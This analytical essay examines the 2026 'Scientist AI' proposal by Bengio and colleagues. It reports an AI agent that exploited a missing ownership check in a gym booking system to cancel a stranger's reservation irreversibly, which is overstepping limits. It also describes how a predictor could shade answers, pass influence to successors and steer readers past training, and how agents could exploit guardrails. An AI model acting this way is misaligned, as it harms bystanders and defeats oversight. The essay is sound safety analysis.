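Shading a few answers could add very little to a predictor's training loss. Suppose the loss is the average squared gap between the predictor's answers and the posterior. An honest predictor that is off by 1 percentage point on every question has a loss of 0.0001. Shading one answer in 1,000 by 3 points adds about 0.0000009, less than a hundredth of the honest predictor's loss. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring training to give a minimum weight to the guardrail's questions about harm. A predictor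 that steered its readers into harm would have to misstate those answers too. If those questions carried a tenth of the total weight, 3-point errors on all of them would add 0.00009, almost as much as the honest predictor's loss. Training could then correct the shading more easily, but only for harms that the designers had thought to specify.

To test its assumptions, the paper proposes searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses, and checking whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the gradients it follows, also singles out the dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it. Researchers also cannot search by sampling networks at random, because random networks almost never reach the low losses at which training ends.

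The paper also gives a weaker result that does not rely on the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. This result does not cover the imperfect networks that people would use in the meantime. It also requires the posterior to be safe, and Christiano's argument is a reason to doubt that it is. The main theorem would not reveal a corrupted posterior either, because it measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm.

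### Knowledge that never reaches the answers

A predictor that shades its answers would in some sense represent the right probability and report a different one. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it internally treats as true "eliciting latent knowledge". To address it, the Scientist AI's training data distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". To explain why someone wrote X, the system has to consider whether X is true, and users can later ask about X directly. The system can also break its reasoning into plain-language statements and assign a probability to each. The probability of a harmful conclusion would then have to be consistent with the probabilities of the steps leading to it, because training penalises inconsistencies.

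Bengio says that this does not solve the whole problem, because the system might still contain knowledge that its answers leave out. He argues that this is acceptable because, with enough data and computing power, the system's confident claims would be reliable, and users could be cautious about everything else.

Shading seems to escape this argument, since a predictor that turns 20% into 30% doesn't claim certainty. Bengio proposes asking instead whether the posterior probability lies in a given range, such as 18% to 22%. That statement is either true or false, so a shading predictor would have to give a confidently wrong answer or say that it didn't know. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and a network with finite training may be confidently wrong on rare questions. Bengio and colleagues also concede that non-verbal representations inside the network could contain beliefs that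 never appear in its explanations. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said that these plain-language statements might drift from their ordinary meaning. He suggested testing for this by comparison with normal language models.

### Notes passed through the world

Critics of the 2025 design also suggested that the system could send messages to itself through its effects on the world. Its answers influence what people do, records of what they did enter the data, and a later version learns from those records. The 2026 rules prevent this within a single training run by keeping the dataset fixed. They allow it between runs, because Bengio and colleagues let observations of what happened after release enter the next run's dataset as ordinary records.

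This gives one predictor some influence over the next but does not by itself pass on a goal. The new dataset would record an old forecast as something the earlier system stated, so the successor would learn to explain the forecast rather than follow it. A note to the successor would also work only if the successor shared the earlier predictor's goal, and a successor that starts from random parameters is no more likely to have that goal than the first predictor was.

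The risk is greater if developers reuse their networks. Suppose they start each year's training from last year's network, maintain several such lines in parallel, and drop the ones whose forecasts came true least often. Predictors that made the world easier to predict would then tend to be kept. In the bank example, the forecast that caused a bank run had about one ninth the expected error of the harmless one, so a line that published such forecasts would look more accurate. Selection across training runs would therefore reward steering even though no single training run would. The rule against selecting predictors by their accuracy after release would forbid this if developers applied it across training runs, but the paper states it for one training process at a time. Developers who have seen one system succeed in use and another fail would also find it hard to keep that knowledge out of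 their next design.

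## Honest answers that lead their readers to do harm

Even if training works and the predictor always reports the right probability, its answers can lead people to do harm. Critics of the 2025 design give the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer. A truthful answer could be a series of steps, one of which is to build an AI agent that works on cancer. Anyone who followed it would be building the kind of system that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.

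The predictor wouldn't write that plan, but it would estimate how likely each proposed plan is to succeed. Suppose an autonomous agent running a laboratory has a 40% chance of finding a cure within ten years, and any other plan has a 1% chance. An honest predictor has to return those numbers, and a reader who wants a cure will choose the agent. The predictor has no preference for agents or cures, but its accurate answers show the reader which plan best serves her goal.

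Counterfactual queries don't help here. The question is already about what happens if a laboratory follows the plan, so the chance of success is 40% whether or not anyone reads the answer.

### Requests for plans

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues conceded that requests for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even in a system trained without a reward. Instrumental goals are subgoals that help with almost any other goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. They reasoned that sampling high-probability plans might mimic maximising a reward, and that pursuing a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules might reveal loopholes in those rules.

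The first concern can arise from ordinary conditional probability. Suppose that one laboratory in 100 would choose to build an agent, that 40% of those laboratories would find a cure, and that 1% of the others would. Someone then asks what a laboratory probably did, given that it found a cure. The laboratories that build an agent and succeed make up 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 of the total, and those that succeed another way make up 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. So 29% of the successful laboratories built an agent (0.004 / 0.0139). A system that sampled its plans from the successful cases would propose an agent 29 times in 100, although only one laboratory in 100 would choose to build one.

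A more ambitious request strengthens the effect. If the cure has to arrive within a year, the agent's chance of success might fall to 10% and the chance of any other plan to 0.01%. The agent would then account for 91% of the successes. The rule against questions with extremely improbable premises limits how ambitious a request can be. But in this example, a cure within a year has about a one in 900 chance, and a rule strict enough to exclude this request would also exclude many legitimate research questions.

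### How the guardrail decides

The guardrail is the reply to the cancer case. In the 2025 version, a second instance of the Scientist AI considers the plausible readings of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the answer would violate at least one of them.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave this check a formula. The designers first specify a harmful event H. The scaffold then asks the predictor how likely H is if the system releases the answer q, and how likely H is if the system gives no answer. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, where the log-odds of p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and subtracts:

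Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(no answer))

Here logit means log-odds, and c is the context, which typically includes the question and may include earlier ones. The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least a threshold α.

For the cancer plan, H might be "an AI agent escapes human control within ten years". Suppose the predictor assigns this a probability of 1% if the system stays silent and 2% if it releases the answer. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, so Δ is about 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 would block this answer but allow one that raised the risk from 1% to 1.6%.

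Using log-odds makes the guardrail strict about rare catastrophes and lenient about harms that are already likely. Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million increases the log-odds by 0.69, which the guardrail blocks unless the designers have set the formula's lower limit above these probabilities. Raising it from 50% to 60% increases the log-odds by only 0.41, which the guardrail allows.

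The guardrail addresses the cancer case, because a predictor without goals can still forecast that people will build the agent and lose control of it. However, the forecast of harm comes from the same kind of system as the forecast of success. If the predictor can forecast that an agent would find a cure but not how it might escape, it will rate the plan highly and the guardrail won't block it.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that situations where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. Such situations are common in medicine. If H covers only agents that escape human control, the guardrail does not account for patients who die because a useful plan was withheld from a laboratory.

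### Many small increases in risk

The guardrail evaluates each answer separately, comparing the risk if it is released with the risk if that answer alone is withheld. Suppose a system releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of H by 0.1. The first raises the risk from 1% to 1.1%. That increase is well within the threshold of 0.5, and so is every later one. If the increases simply add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which takes the risk from 1% to 99.6%. The guardrail would still allow the hundredth answer, because the risk is already above 99% and one more release changes it little.

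Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and therefore require a separate condition for the whole deployment. Even if the ideal posterior replaced the trained network, the guarded system must not raise the log-odds of H by more than a set total, compared with a system that never answers. They say somebody must check or assume this condition for each harm and each deployment; the safety theorem cannot replace it. If the system would exceed the total with the ideal posterior, better training brings the deployed system closer to a dangerous one.

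Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted total among the answers. If the total is 0.5 and the system will give 100 answers, each may add 0.005, which is roughly an increase from 1% to 1.005%. To enforce that limit, the predictor would have to detect differences of 0.005 percentage points, and an error of 0.1 points would be 20 times too large. A widely used system would give far more than 100 answers, so each share would be even smaller. They leave other schemes to future work, including a running total and a reset after each episode. With a running total, the allowance would eventually run out, and the system could then release only answers that add no risk. A reset would leave out risks that build up across episodes.

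Harm can also accumulate through refusals. If someone submits 100 candidate designs for a weapon and asks whether each would work, the guardrail releases low probabilities for the 97 useless designs and withholds its answer for the other three. The user then learns which three to pursue. The test for single answers misses this because it treats a refusal as the harmless baseline. The condition on the whole deployment would count it because the comparison there is with a system that refuses every question, which would reveal nothing.

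### Who decides what counts as harm

Everything in the formula depends on how H is defined. Bengio and colleagues say that people should choose H, but they leave open which H is right, calling this a "very difficult normative question". They add that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably be enough to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. They think an imperfect H is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

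That argument is more convincing when applied to the predictor than to its users. Consequence-invariant training does not reward the predictor for finding gaps in H. But a user who submits a thousand plans and adopts the most promising one that passes is searching for gaps, even if she doesn't mean to. If H covers only escaping agents, an effective plan that risks releasing a dangerous virus will pass.

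The designers can at least write H in ordinary language. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Bengio said that it is essentially impossible to write a mathematical formula for harm where people and society are involved. His system would instead hedge across the possible meanings of a description of harm.

How much protection this gives depends on how the system combines the meanings. Suppose H is "serious harm to patients". On a reading with 90% of the weight, an answer leaves the risk at 1%. On a broader reading with the other 10%, it raises the risk from 1% to 6%. The average risk after release is 1.5%, a rise of 0.41 in log-odds, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the answer is released. On the broader reading alone, the rise is 1.84, well above the threshold. The 2025 proposal, which counted a violation of any plausible reading, would be more cautious here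 than averaging. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* suggests similar caution, in which the guardrail receives a range of harm estimates and judges by the highest. The guardrail could then release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision.

Designers must also decide when influencing a reader counts as harm. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested withholding predictions that would influence the world in ways that violate ethical guidelines, for example by influencing an election. But useful answers also influence people. Suppose a voter asks whether a minister took a bribe, and the evidence supports a probability of 95%. If H is "an answer changes the result of an election", the guardrail might withhold this answer even though voters need it. If H is "an answer states something false", the guardrail would let an operator publish accurate answers about one party's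 scandals and none about the other's.

A better test might be whether readers would still accept an answer's influence if they knew how the system had chosen what to tell them. The voter would presumably accept the 95%, and readers of the one-sided selection would object. A predictor could estimate this like any other probability. Yet the cancer plan would pass, because its reader knows what she is getting and welcomes it, even though much of the danger falls on other people. Designers would need to judge both how an answer influences its reader and what the reader is likely to do next.

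### What the safety argument leaves out

The 2026 safety argument covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse of honest answers, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents that developers build on the predictor.

The cancer case isn't misuse, since the reader means well, but the theorem doesn't cover it either. Whether the guardrail stops the plan depends on how clearly the evidence shows the danger. If no comparable agent has ever escaped, the risk may be low under the posterior. The system would then release the plan even though the predictor matched the posterior exactly.

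Bengio and colleagues were already concerned about misuse in 2025, and gave bioweapon design and election propaganda as examples. They proposed the guardrail as one defence, but an operator who wants to do harm can remove it. They said technical measures alone would not be enough, and also called for laws and international treaties.

A simple program can turn the predictor into an agent. It lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carries out the one most likely to succeed, includes the result in the next query, and repeats. The program supplies the memory that the predictor lacks. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user might build such an agent intentionally or by accident.

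In the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one commenter argued that the system is an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. Another replied that powerful agents are worrying because they choose outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle's answers depend only on what is true, so people who respond to them differently will get different results. A further comment raised the harder case of someone who asks the oracle what code to put into a robot and installs whatever it recommends.

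The reply seems right about the predictor, and it shows why acting on a weather forecast doesn't turn the forecast into an agent. In the robot case, however, the owner selects the code for its effects, and the highest-scoring code may reach the owner's goal even when people get in its way. The commenter who defended the oracle accepted that a program connecting the oracle to the world in a loop could easily produce dangerous agency, but was much less worried about requests for plans.

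### From a predictor to an agent

Bengio now wants to build such an agent himself. In the 80,000 Hours interview with its host, Wiblin, recorded on 16 April 2026, he said that his presentations had focused on non-agentic predictors and that his communication "could have been better". He explained that once an honest predictor exists, developers can ask it how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions based on the answers. Wiblin pointed out that critics had once objected to the plan because it made an oracle too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio replied that the agent could keep the predictor's safety guarantees.

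Bengio mainly worries that an agent will learn to exploit its guardrail. If developers train the agent and guardrail separately, the agent may find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. He called the fully adversarial case hopeless, since no neural network is perfect. He would therefore use one network as both agent and guardrail, and have it estimate how reliable its own answers are. Training would stop the agent from optimising too hard where the harm estimates are uncertain.

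In their paper dated July 2026, Bengio and colleagues do not prove that this works. They leave the design of a full agent to later research, and warn that training the predictor on feedback from its actions would again select for consequences, which the current design excludes. The guarantee for the agent therefore needs a separate argument.

Critics can reply that the change of emphasis proves their point, because people will add agency to any useful predictor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight pushes developers toward autonomy, and that the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous agents. The argument is persuasive, and Bengio himself says that the world is demanding agents.

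If agents will be built anyway, making the predictor safe solves only part of the problem. Lu and Bengio (2026) argued in *AI Safety* in September that model design and system-level assurance complement each other. System-level assurance means the controls around a model, such as limits on its tools and permissions, independent checks and monitoring. People would define the goals, boundaries, unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. Before an agent installed a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate how likely the patch was to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. The surrounding system could then allow the installation, ask for a different plan or refer the decision to a person.

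Lu and Bengio describe an incident that shows why an agent needs both kinds of protection. An Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the list. The man told it to reverse this, but it couldn't. A good predictor could have foreseen that a stranger would lose her place, but the guardrail would have stopped the agent only if its designers had counted that as a harm. An ordinary ownership check in the booking system would have blocked the cancellation without any forecast.
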